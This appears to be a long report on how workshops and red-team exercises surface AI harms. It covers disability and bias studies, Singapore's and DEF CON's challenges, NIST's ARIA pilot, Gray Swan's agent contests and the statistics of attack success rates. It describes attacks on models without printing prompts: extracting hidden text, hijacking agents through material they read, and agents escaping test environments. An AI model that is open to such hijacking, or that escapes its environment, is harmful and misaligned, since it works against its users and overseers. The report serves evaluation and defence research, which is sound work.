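Earlier community studies of image generators show how sessions can identify new categories of harm. In a study by Qadri and colleagues, participants met in groups of seven to nine and identified three kinds of failure. Sometimes the generator did not recognise the subject. A prompt for Heer Ranjha, a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, produced a lone man dressed like a monarch. Sometimes the generator defaulted to a dominant culture, for instance by putting Hindi text in pictures of Bangladesh. It also repeated stereotypes, such as showing Peshawar as a dusty street with a few rickshaws. Participants saw only four pictures per prompt, which the researchers say is too few to estimate how often these failures happen.

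Mack (2024), in *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, reported similar stereotyping from eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) studied the topic with software that records which concepts appear in generated pictures and can do so for thousands of them. For "a person with a chronic illness", the pictures often showed people in hospital beds with their faces covered. People still have to judge whether such details are demeaning.

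Remedies that come out of a session need testing as much as the harms do, because participants' preferences can also cause problems. In a follow-up study, *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), participants wanted the people in the pictures to "look" disabled, which sometimes reinforced stereotypes.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) is the most complete recent attempt to use workshops to measure a rate of harm, in this case from chatbots. The researchers held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people recruited through a disability employee network. Participants and red-teaming specialists identified ways AI had failed disabled users, and a smaller group refined these into 12 categories of harm. Some of these harms would be hard to find by searching for insults. One is "digital strain",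 when a long or badly organised answer overloads a person who has difficulty processing text. Another is behaviour reinforcement, such as when a user who feels unsafe leaving home asks what could go wrong outside and the model gives a thorough list that reinforces the fear.

The team then wrote 175 prompts and gave each one to three language models. Two people from a pool of four labelled each of the 525 answers as harmful or safe. The pairs agreed on 382 answers and judged 67 of those (17.5 per cent) harmful. A fifth person decided the other 143, which raised the share of all answers judged harmful to 23.6 per cent.

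That rate depends heavily on how the team settled the disputes. The overall rate would be 13 per cent if none of the disputed answers were harmful and 40 per cent if all of them were. The fifth person was an expert in red teaming without lived experience of disability who, according to the paper, flagged fewer subtle harms than labellers whose experience matched the category. Agreement was lowest on pity, where it was barely better than chance. More labellers would give a steadier average, but they might still disagree about what counts as pity, because disabled people also disagree about it.

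Even if nobody disputed the rate, it would apply only to these prompts, which the team wrote to provoke particular harms. More than half were adversarial. The ordinary questions produced harmful answers 13.9 per cent of the time, but the rate for disabled users' questions in general may be different.

Unlike *Queering the Audits*, the study compares its results with those of automatic filters. A filter for unsafe content in general caught 1 per cent of the answers that the labellers had judged harmful, and a filter for hate speech caught 2 per cent. This is good evidence that the workshops' categories cover harms that such filters miss, though a careful technical audit might have caught more.

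Sessions can also show in what way a harm is serious. The disability team rated urgency, legal consequences and harm to the person separately, because dangerous cooking advice for a blind person may be legal, and an answer that discourages someone from voting may not put them in physical danger. The labellers ranked the categories in almost the same order, but their typical scores ranged from 2 to 4 out of 5 because they used the scale differently, so their ranking is more useful than any single score.

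### Harms people have met and harms they expect

The *Queering the Audits* worksheet included a question about what harms "could occur". This is reasonable for an imagined system, but the answers can mix participants' personal experience, things they have read and things they fear. These support different conclusions, even when a paper groups them under the same theme.

| What a participant reports | Example | What it supports |
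|---|---|---|
| It happened to me | ChatGPT mixed up two Māui stories in my lesson plan | The failure occurred at least once, if the account is accurate |
| I heard that it happened | A colleague's pupil copied a false date | A lead to follow up |
| I see it in what you showed me | The pineapple puzzle is offensive | The output exists and this person objects to it |
| I expect it to happen | Pupils will rely too much on AI | A possible harm to look for |

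Organisers can distinguish problems participants have experienced from those they have heard about or think could happen by asking about each separately. In the survey for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), people read a scenario and said whether they had heard of similar real cases. Some then described what might go wrong, how likely it was and what could follow from it. The same questions would work on a workshop sheet, with one more about whether the problem had happened to the participant.

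Zhao and colleagues asked about personal experience, and half of the 22 educators said they had met bias when using AI for teaching. This is more informative than a list of fears, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the share of Hawai'i's teachers who have met bias, because participants chose to come after school and may have been unusually interested in AI. Even a random sample of 22 would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The figure also doesn't measure how often each teacher met bias, so a teacher who saw one biased answer in a thousand would count the same as one who saw them every day.

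Anticipated harms can deserve action before anyone has experienced them. The Norwegian metalworkers of the 1970s predicted that a planning system would require overtime, and their prediction was persuasive because they could explain how the system would cause it. Auditors can check each step of such an explanation, which they cannot do when a participant says only that AI will make inequality worse.

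### Who sets the agenda

A company can invite people to a workshop after it has decided what to build. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which community involvement lends legitimacy to a project while its organisers keep the power and most of the benefit. They note that people already do unpaid work for AI, for example when they label pictures to prove to a website that they are human. Short consultations have another weakness: organisers may listen and change nothing. They consider a long-term partnership that benefits both sides the fairest arrangement, but doubt that a company selling one product to everybody can easily sustain one.

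*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) connects this criticism to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. In interviews for *Going public* (2023), several staff at AI companies also raised concerns about exploiting marginalised participants, and two used the term "participation washing" themselves.

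Late consultation limits what a session can reveal, though it doesn't make a participant's account of a harm less true. Bondre argues in an essay on participation in AI that even in well-designed sessions, people struggle to conclude "don't build this", because the funding and timetables are planned around a technical product.

Workshop participants may question whether a system should exist even when they weren't asked to, if the format allows it. *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023) describes a Queer in AI workshop on bias bounties, contests in which a company rewards people for finding harmful behaviour in its systems. Some of the organisers had entered Twitter's bounty in 2021 and felt that its scoring rules missed common harms to queer people. The organisers asked nine teams to help write better rules. The teams also asked who should run such contests, whether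 reporting a harm could reveal someone's sexuality, and whether some systems should exist at all. One idea was to let affected communities veto a system.

Dennler and colleagues conclude that communities should own the bounties. Only two of the nine teams discussed ownership and incentives directly, though five raised some concern about control. Seven discussed how systems misrepresent identity. These counts show what came up in conversation, not how many queer people hold each view. The argument for community ownership is that a company has little reason to look for harms that could cost it money or expose it to lawsuits, and this argument would be just as strong if only one team had made it.

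Some organisers have since given participants more control. In the disability study by Kim and colleagues, participants could veto any category they did not find meaningful. But a category also had to be visible in a model's outputs, so a harm like the carer's, where every answer looks correct, might not have qualified. The researchers work for Microsoft and acknowledge that they may have had a motive to choose harms the company could fix. One of the three models was Microsoft's own, and it had the lowest rate of harmful answers. The labellers did not know which model had written each answer. This reduces the risk of favouritism in the labels but not in the choice of prompts.

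Another Microsoft project moved from naming harms to defining good images of disabled people. For *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked for three months with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or impaired vision. Each organisation signed a contract that included payment and agreed to assemble a library of 400 images showing how its community wished to appear. Members of the organisations co-wrote the paper. Microsoft, however, had chosen the topic and the kinds of disability, after its own tests showed that image generators depicted those disabilities particularly badly.

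Bondre's example of fuller control is a project on feminicide, the gender-related killing of women. Activists who were already recording these killings helped researchers design the datasets and models and decide which deaths should count as feminicide. Every later figure depends on that definition, and consulting the activists after the data collection would have been too late to change it.

*RelAItionship Building* helps explain why such partnerships are uncommon. Kim, Balloli and their co-authors interviewed five researchers about how they find community partners, and all five relied heavily on personal contacts. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profit organisations without starting a collaboration. Another said that researchers always work "in the wake of" whatever their university has done to a community. Funders seldom pay for the months it takes to build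 trust, or for maintaining a system afterwards.

Three of the five researchers interviewed said that partner organisations were no longer using the algorithms built for them, often because the researchers had moved on or the organisation had changed how it collected data. Some partners had gained in other ways, such as funding or better records. The interviewees recommended longer relationships that begin before anyone has chosen the problem. The advice is plausible, but all the interviewees were researchers, and the community organisations were not asked whether the partnerships had been worth their time.

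## Red-team exercises by experts, crowds and the public

Red-teamers have to make an AI system misbehave, and someone then has to judge whether it did, whereas people in a workshop can describe a harm without using the system. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, and finds that most exercises on generative AI follow four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the results so that developers can fix faults and test later models.

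### One exercise from start to finish

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran an exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that arranges public tests of AI. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes every stage.

The organisers wanted to know whether language models repeat cultural stereotypes in everyday use. They first asked experts from nine Asian countries which stereotypes mattered most. The experts met in two online workshops, brought examples from their own countries and voted. The discussion started from a list of biases written for the United States, but the Indian experts put caste first, although it was not on the list. The Vietnamese experts raised bias against the young, because older people command more respect in Vietnam. These choices settled much of the exercise's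 threat model, which is the set of harms, attackers and settings a test is designed to consider.

The 54 recruits were specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Few knew how to test a language model, so the organisers trained them. Each country's team received three of four models under code names. Testers were instructed to behave like ordinary users and send no more than three messages per attempt. They flagged answers they thought were biased and wrote down why. A successful attempt earned three points if it took one message and one point if it took three, with bonuses for finding several kinds of bias.

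Trained annotators then marked each flagged answer as harmful or not, and accepted 1,335 of 2,209. In one accepted case, a model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A judge who didn't know Singapore might have seen only three ordinary names. However, a model that assigned those names at random would produce this pairing one time in six, so the tester would have to repeat the request many times to show a pattern.

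Some of the report's main figures reflect the exercise as much as the models. Gender bias accounted for 26 per cent of the successes, more than any other category, but also for 26 per cent of the flagged answers. Testers needed only one message for 86 per cent of the successes, but the scoring rewarded them for using only one. Annotators accepted 67 per cent of the flagged answers in regional languages and 49 per cent of those in English. IMDA takes the gap as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, though it warns that the testers' language skills affected the result. The annotators also differed, with staff connected with IMDA scoring the English answers and an annotator for each country scoring the rest.

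IMDA found that judging the flagged answers was the hardest part of the project. Annotators struggled to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful" in borderline cases. For example, one tester flagged a model for suggesting that a man from the Indian state of Bihar look for a partner in Bihar's cities, although many people there prefer a partner from their own region. In a follow-up online exercise, 308 people flagged 3,104 answers, and annotators accepted 1,887 of them.

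### Four kinds of red team

Singapore's organisers invited specialists from outside the companies. Other exercises recruit differently, which affects what testers can access and what they have reason to look for.

| Red team | Access | Incentive | What it tends to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house experts | Early versions, and sometimes the system's internals | A salary, and pressure not to delay the release | Harms on the company's or regulator's list |
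| Paid crowds | A test version, through a web page | Payment for completed tasks | Harms named in the instructions, in large numbers |
| Public events | A test version, often for less than an hour | Curiosity, points and a chance to learn | Set challenges that a newcomer can finish |
| Prize contests | A test version for days or weeks, with private rounds for the best | Money, rank and future work | Difficult failures that a judge can confirm |

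These differences between expert, crowd and public red teaming are tendencies, and many exercises mix the approaches. For example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic paid crowd workers to attack its models in 2022 and published 38,961 of the attempts. A paid crowd can produce that many because each task is short and the instructions are standard. There are far fewer in-house experts, but they can test a model before anyone else has seen it and ask the engineers how it works.

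### Pressure on in-house teams

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, so the main study covers 15. Some worked inside technology companies, others for outside contractors or universities.

Few of the testers Ren and colleagues questioned drew on research with users. Asked whom the testing was meant to protect, they gave vague answers that ranged from teenagers to people who are easily misled. One tester said he tried to take the user's perspective himself. A company that did bring in users chose especially aggressive ones to act as attackers. Such users might well break a chatbot, but they are unlikely to notice what would confuse an anxious claimant.

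Testers often used lists of terms instead of involving users. One expert helped test a government-developed chatbot against four to five thousand sensitive terms, which government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion had compiled. He and his colleagues tried to make the chatbot repeat the terms. This kind of test measures compliance with the list, so it would miss a harmful answer that uses none of the terms. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, which she thought was enough to avoid a regulator's attention.

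Eleven of the 15 also placed testing late, after the software had been built, and the other four placed it just before release, when a serious finding means expensive changes. One tester recalled that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that the red team should let the defending engineers win. Another said that managers had ordered his team to stop after it gained access to the inner workings of a weather-forecasting system. Red teams were usually smaller and more junior than the opposing engineers. On one project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team was four part-time interns.

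Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on existing ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Some used AI for narrower tasks, such as varying test material.

Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and referrals, all in one country, so 11 out of 15 does not estimate the rate across the industry. The interviews also include only the testers' accounts. They are better read as evidence that at least some red teams have stopped because a manager told them to, and that a reader of the company's final report would have no way of knowing.

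### Hackers and students at DEF CON

At public events, outsiders rather than the company do the testing, at least for a few days. The best-known took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, after the White House had announced that leading AI developers would take part. The organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* counts 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations with eight language models. According to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, 220 participants were community-college students and people from organisations usually left out of new technology at first.

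Participants had 50 minutes to attempt any of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit-card number or to claim that it was a licensed therapist. The organisers' final report, as summarised in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, records 2,702 submissions. Judges accepted 76 per cent of submissions on faulty maths, 61 per cent on false geography and 45 per cent on false legal information, but it was harder to make the models break their own rules.

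These percentages are shares of what people chose to submit. At least about 85 per cent of the conversations led to no submission, either because the attempt failed or because the participant ran out of time or interest. The average challenge received about 129 submissions, so the figure for any one topic may be based on fairly few.

The final report had authors from Google and Cohere, two of the companies with models in the exercise. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the authors' statement that they worked independently, though the event's partners received the report in advance for review.

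The 2024 event required a different kind of evidence. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model, and a panel from the model's own safety programme judged their reports, according to *To Err is AI* (2024). To win a cash bounty, a participant had to show that OLMo's documentation needed to tell the public more about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. Such a finding is more useful to a developer than a transcript of one bad answer. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, welcomed the emphasis on rigour.

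### NIST's comparison with ordinary use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which is especially informative because it included red teaming alongside two other kinds of test. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled in the red teaming, which took place in autumn 2024 and was open to any adult living in the United States.

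NIST used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Testers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, which stood in for private or hazardous information. They also tried to make a meal planner ignore a diet and a travel planner state falsehoods confidently. An application could fail by withholding permitted information as well as by releasing protected information. Many exercises count only improper releases, so a chatbot that refused every request would do well in them. But it is uncertain how much a model's tendency to reveal plot twists predicts about how it would handle medical records.

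In the other two tests, NIST put a fixed list of questions to each application and had ordinary users try it for everyday purposes. NIST (2025) published example scores, from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), for how far three applications fell short of being valid and reliable.

| Application | Fixed questions | Red teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
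| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because each had a different task, but it is useful to compare a single application's results across the tests. The meal planner did worst on the fixed list, a handful of everyday questions about a Fourth of July cookout for guests with allergies and other needs. The television guide did worst in ordinary use, but this result is weaker because it comes from the users' own ratings. The annotators' scores for the guide were slightly worse under red teaming than in ordinary use. The users' ratings also all fall on exact steps of the questionnaire's scale, which could mean that very few people supplied them.

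Annotators recorded 49 failures of an application's rules in the 267 judgments that NIST describes as calibrated. The count combines all three kinds of test, so it does not give a success rate for the red team.

The 30 highest scorers in the public round tested office software from four suppliers at a security conference that October. Kennedy and colleagues say these testers also assessed whether NIST's list of AI risks was a useful guide for red teaming. NIST has continued the wider programme and in September 2026 published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

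### Contests with prizes and hidden targets

Singapore's second exercise, in January 2026, avoided most of the arguments over judging because success meant extracting a hidden piece of text. More than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to do this on simulated applications, according to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026). Every tester solved at least one of the seven challenges in English and one in a regional language, but only six testers solved all seven in both.

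This time, IMDA calculated success rates from all attempts and sorted them into four broad types. Regional-language applications failed more often in two types (59 per cent against 48, and 53 against 22). The rates were nearly equal in the third type, and English applications failed more often in the fourth (38 per cent against 26). This is better evidence of a language gap than the 2024 figures, because the challenges were the same in both languages and nobody had to decide what counted as bias. The comparison is still imperfect, because testers who had already solved a challenge in one language would have found it easier in the other.

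Prize contests attract far more attempts. In spring 2025, the US security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one on AI agents, which can take actions such as sending e-mails or moving money. The organisers' paper (Zou et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3 per cent, made an agent break its rules. Every agent did so at least once (The Decoder, *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*). The organisers turned the results into a private benchmark, which they planned to update through later contests.

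Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for a competition that tests whether outsiders can hijack agents through material the agents read while working. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes. Public contestants test models with their safeguards in place. In private rounds, vetted testers sometimes work on models without safeguards. These testers may learn more about what a model can do, but they cannot tell the public because they have signed non-disclosure agreements.

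The contest's rules also address the risk of agents acting outside human control, which chatbots seldom posed. A person must direct every agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The company also tests whether agents can escape its simulated environments and monitors them for signs that they have.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. Contestants could usually defeat even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Agents are harder to test, and Fredrikson says that fewer people are now able and willing to test them. In response, the platform has added beginners' challenges and training certificates. If the trend continues, contests will depend more on technical specialists, who may be no better than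 anyone else at recognising a caste stereotype or a misleading answer about rent support.

### Assigning people to harms they know

One response to that problem is to choose testers for what they know about a harm. Weidinger and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, made an early attempt in *STAR*. They had testers look for abuse or stereotypes aimed at their own groups, and had raters from inside and outside each group judge the answers. They also generated the testers' instructions from a set of variables, such as the rule to break and the group to target, so that testers covered combinations they might not have thought of.

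Raters judging harms to their own group were more likely to decide that a model had broken the rules. Weidinger and colleagues regard these ratings as more sensitive. That seems reasonable for stereotypes that outsiders might not recognise, but the study had no independent list of correct verdicts to check the ratings against. When raters disagreed, *STAR* had another person decide instead of averaging the scores.

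Later exercises have used the same idea in different ways. Testers in Singapore's 2024 exercise looked for stereotypes about their own countries. In the study by Kim, Tanase and Mallon, disabled people helped define the harms.

*PersonaTeaming* (2026) builds this idea into software. It starts from the premise that automated red teaming usually specifies a type of risk and a style of attack but not who is asking. Its tool lets people write a persona, a short description of an imagined user, and an AI model rewrites test prompts to suit it. This costs less than recruiting people and spares them some exposure to disturbing material. But a persona contains only what its author knows. For example, a developer could describe a home carer with irregular hours without realising that she might have to guess her monthly income.

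Matching people to harms can also give the most unpleasant work to the people those harms affect. In one company that Ren and colleagues heard about, managers gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women. They did this because men had complained or left and they thought women were less likely to quit, not because women might notice more. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support.

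### What a success proves

When a red-teamer makes a system fail, it shows that the failure can occur in the version and setting they used. That can be enough to justify a repair, especially if they can reproduce the failure.

A red-team exercise does not give a rate of harm for ordinary use, because it does not sample ordinary users or their messages. Suppose red-teamers get false advice about eligibility from the housing chatbot in 40 of 200 attempts, or 20 per cent. If only one claimant in 1,000 writes anything like those messages, and the chatbot answers everyone else correctly, the rate in ordinary use is 0.02 per cent. But if the chatbot also misleads everybody whose hours vary, and a third of claimants are in that position, the rate is above 33 per cent. The red-team result is compatible with both rates. NIST's meal planner shows that a system can do worse on everyday questions than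 under attack.

A low success rate is also little reassurance against determined attackers, who can keep trying and need only one success. In the 2025 agent contest, about 3.3 per cent of attempts succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, someone who tried 100 times would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from their failures and some targets are tougher than others.

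Estimating a rate of harm requires a different kind of test from red teaming. NIST designed the ordinary-user trials in ARIA to show whether an application had good or bad effects, how often, and for whom.

A successful attack also doesn't show whether harm would follow. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-team exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could have acted on it. Red teams also don't usually report what the same person could have done with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues propose experiments in which some people attempt a safe stand-in for a harmful task with an AI model's help and others attempt it without. The difference in their results would measure how much the model adds. This comparison matters most for dangerous instructions and is less necessary when the output itself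 does the harm, as when a chatbot abuses a user.

### Data & Society's case for a limited role

Friedler, Singh and colleagues, in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief from the US research institute Data & Society, argue that red teaming works best when everyone can agree on what counts as a flaw, such as a model revealing a hidden credit-card number. Testers asked to find "unfair" behaviour without an agreed definition will argue about the results. Friedler and colleagues add that an exercise needs outside access, published findings, and people with the money and authority to fix the flaws. It should not serve as a seal of approval, because it covers only the tests that somebody ran.

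Singapore's two exercises support the point about definitions. In 2024, when the subject was bias, annotators rejected or disputed about 40 per cent of the answers flagged on site, while the 2026 test of hidden text left little to dispute. The 2024 exercise was still worth running, because it produced examples that a test of hidden text could not have found, and the experts had agreed beforehand on which biases mattered in their countries. Red-team results are harder to interpret when people disagree about what counts as harm, but organisers can reduce the difficulty by involving the people concerned before testing starts.

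Friedler and colleagues say that red teaming cannot replace enforceable rights, outside audits or a public say in how organisations use AI. At DEF CON, the organisers had fixed all 21 challenges in advance, so participants could not add one for a failure that nobody had anticipated. Singh and colleagues similarly object that public events let people evaluate systems that companies have already built but give them no direct part in shaping systems still under development.

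Kennedy and colleagues argue for public red teaming on the grounds that the people best able to run large tests mostly work for AI companies, and that smaller firms building on those companies' models often can't afford to check them. A public body that organises an exercise can supply testers and knowledge of local norms. Several of these researchers belong to Humane Intelligence, which organised the exercises they describe, so they have a stake in the method. Their argument about scarce expertise is still persuasive, and Fredrikson's account of a shrinking pool of testers strengthens it.

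Another argument for these events is that they have value apart from the faults they find. A paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, based on 28 interviews, distinguishes feedback that helps a company improve its product from feedback that lets the public debate what the product should do. One of its examples is a 2024 event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, where participants both tested AI and tried out uses for it in Black people's daily lives. One bad answer can be enough to start a public debate, however often it occurs, but the debate has to reach whoever can act on it. Tenants who make the housing chatbot reveal an address can expect the supplier to fix the leak, but the housing office has to decide whether claimants should have to use a chatbot at all.

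## Would another group reach the same findings?

A supplier can repair every fault one red team found and still know little about its chatbot if a second team would have found different faults. Agreement between two teams is the number of findings they share divided by the total number of distinct findings. Suppose two teams examine the housing chatbot separately. One finds 40 problems, the other finds 30, and 12 problems are on both lists. The lists have 70 entries, but 12 problems appear twice, so there are 58 distinct problems. Agreement is 12/58, or 21 per cent.

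The same overlap looks better as a share of the shorter list, 40 per cent of which also appears on the longer one. Agreement also cannot reach 100 per cent when the lists differ in length. If the first team had found everything the second did, agreement would have been 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. Somebody also has to decide whether entries from the two teams, such as "refuses people with irregular hours" and "income question is unclear", describe the same problem. If a more lenient reader matched six further pairs, the teams would share 18 of 52 problems, and agreement would rise to 35 per cent.

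### The evaluator effect

Usability specialists, who look for features of a product that confuse its users, have measured for decades how often different evaluators find the same problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed eleven studies in *The evaluator effect* (2003). Average agreement between two people who examined the same system with the same method ranged from 5 to 65 per cent across the studies. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed about what the problems were and how serious they were.

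Evaluators' findings differ partly because they see different things, but much of the difference remains when they see the same thing. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, had four evaluators watch the same four recorded sessions. They listed 93 problems between them. All four found 20 per cent of these, and 46 per cent were on only one person's list. They agreed more on severe problems, of which all four found 41 per cent.

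A later review by Sauro, *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, covers 33 results, with a median agreement of 27 per cent. The lowest, 4 per cent, came from a study in which four teams tested a desktop calendar using whatever methods, tasks and test users they liked. They found 162 problems, and only one was on all four lists. Sauro gives a median of 59 per cent for studies in which the evaluators watched the same people, but the ten results his table marks as belonging to this group have a median of about 50. The other 23 have a median of 17. By either figure, agreement is much higher when evaluators work from the same material, but two people watching the same session still share only about half of what they report. Only one study in the review explained the method used to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same problem.

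Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute disagreement between evaluators to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. All three are common in workshops and red-team exercises on AI, and "harmful" is at least as vague as "confusing". Agreement in these exercises is probably not much higher, although that is an inference from another field. Hertzum and Jacobsen's simplest remedy, using several evaluators, would help here too.

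### What red-teamers are told to do

Two red teams may also disagree because their organisers gave them different instructions. Psychologists use the term "framing effect" for the way the wording of a problem changes how people respond to it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, looked for a similar effect in red teaming. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 used human attackers and 190 were automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others listed and defined categories of harm.

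The researchers' experiment used five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and the South Korean university KAIST. An AI model rewrote each set nine times, covering three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, for a total of 45 versions. For bodily harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added a request for instructions to make a particular poison.

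The same AI attacker then wrote 100 prompts for each version and refined them by a standard automated method. The researchers sent the prompts to five models in 22,500 attempts, 20,812 of which produced usable results. A different AI model scored every answer out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples included | 21.7% |
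| No examples | 14.4% |
| Harm defined | 15.1% |
| Harm not defined | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named more narrowly | 16.1% |
| One specific harm named | 17.3% |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, whereas a formal definition may prompt a model to refuse. That could be right, but the evidence on examples and definitions is observational. The researchers chose which harm to name and how precisely, and applied every combination to all five sets of instructions. They did not vary examples, definitions or length separately, but used those in the original instructions. The overall success rate implies that two of the five sets had examples and two had definitions, so the gap between 21.7 and 14.4 per cent is a difference between two organisations' instructions and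 three others'. Those instructions differed in many other ways, and making thousands of attempts with each does not separate the causes.

The results for the type of harm are firmer. Narrower wording reduced the attacker's success rate from 19.2 to 15.3 per cent for autonomy and from 14.6 to 12.5 per cent for physical harm. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent at the middle level, then rose to 22.7 per cent at the narrowest. On one well-protected model, attacks succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3 per cent when they named the poison. An attacker with broad instructions can look for something easier, so the two rates partly measure different tasks.

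Feffer and colleagues compared the size of these effects using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The harm named typically shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and the model tested shifted them by about 1.31. Those shifts would raise a success rate of 17 per cent, close to the overall average, to about 20 and 21 per cent respectively. The results of two red teams looking for different harms in one model could therefore differ almost as much as those of one team testing two models. Both factors are rough because they come from only three harms and five models.

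Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a more advanced model as the attacker, and again when they made that model the target. But all the attackers were programs. A person might skim the instructions, ask the organiser what they mean or rely on experience instead, and the researchers say that their simulations cannot replace studies with people. Their advice to publish the instructions along with the results is still sound, because a reader who sees that a housing chatbot resisted 95 per cent of attacks needs to know whether the testers were looking for wrong advice about eligibility or for insults.

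An automated attacker's results can also vary from one run to the next. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had each of four AI models try to break into the same deliberately weak server 100 times. Depending on the model, between 25 and 85 of the runs fully succeeded. One model succeeded in 56 runs and used 98 different strategies. Two teams that each ran that model once would have got the same outcome only about half the time. The models were fairly old, and a service outage cut short many runs by one of them. The target was also an ordinary server rather than an AI system, so the study measures variation in the attacker alone. The results are still a good reason to distrust single runs, and Erdem notes that earlier studies of this kind typically ran each model between one and ten times.

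### When two success rates are comparable

Because testers publish attack success rates as percentages, readers naturally compare them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that two rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and each is a valid measurement of it. To define that quantity, testers need to state what counts as a success, which harmful requests they want to draw conclusions about, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Red-team studies quite often compare rates that estimate different quantities, which is like comparing patients' two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

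In one case, researchers reported that a new attack succeeded 89 per cent of the time and an older one 31 per cent. They had collected one answer to each harmful request for the older attack, but for the new one they collected 392 answers to each request and judged the answer that looked most harmful.

If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

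1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If an attack has a 2 per cent chance of working on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. A company that reports 2 per cent and a critic who reports 64 per cent could therefore be describing the same test, with the same attack and the same model.

Converting the success rate per try into the rate over many tries requires knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose that 2 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 98 never do. The average success rate is 2 per cent per try, and the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is still 2 per cent after 50 tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports a milder version of this effect in a test that varied how randomly a model chose its words. Success on a single try stayed near 20 per cent at most settings, but the share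 of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance each time.

Repeating a plain request can work about as well as a sophisticated attack. The same researchers put 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, without using any attack method, and found that 83 per cent succeeded at least once in 50 tries. An earlier study had reported 31 per cent for a single try and 88 per cent for the best of 17 attack methods, using about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83 and 88 per cent is not exact, but the sophisticated method probably added little to the effect of repeated tries.

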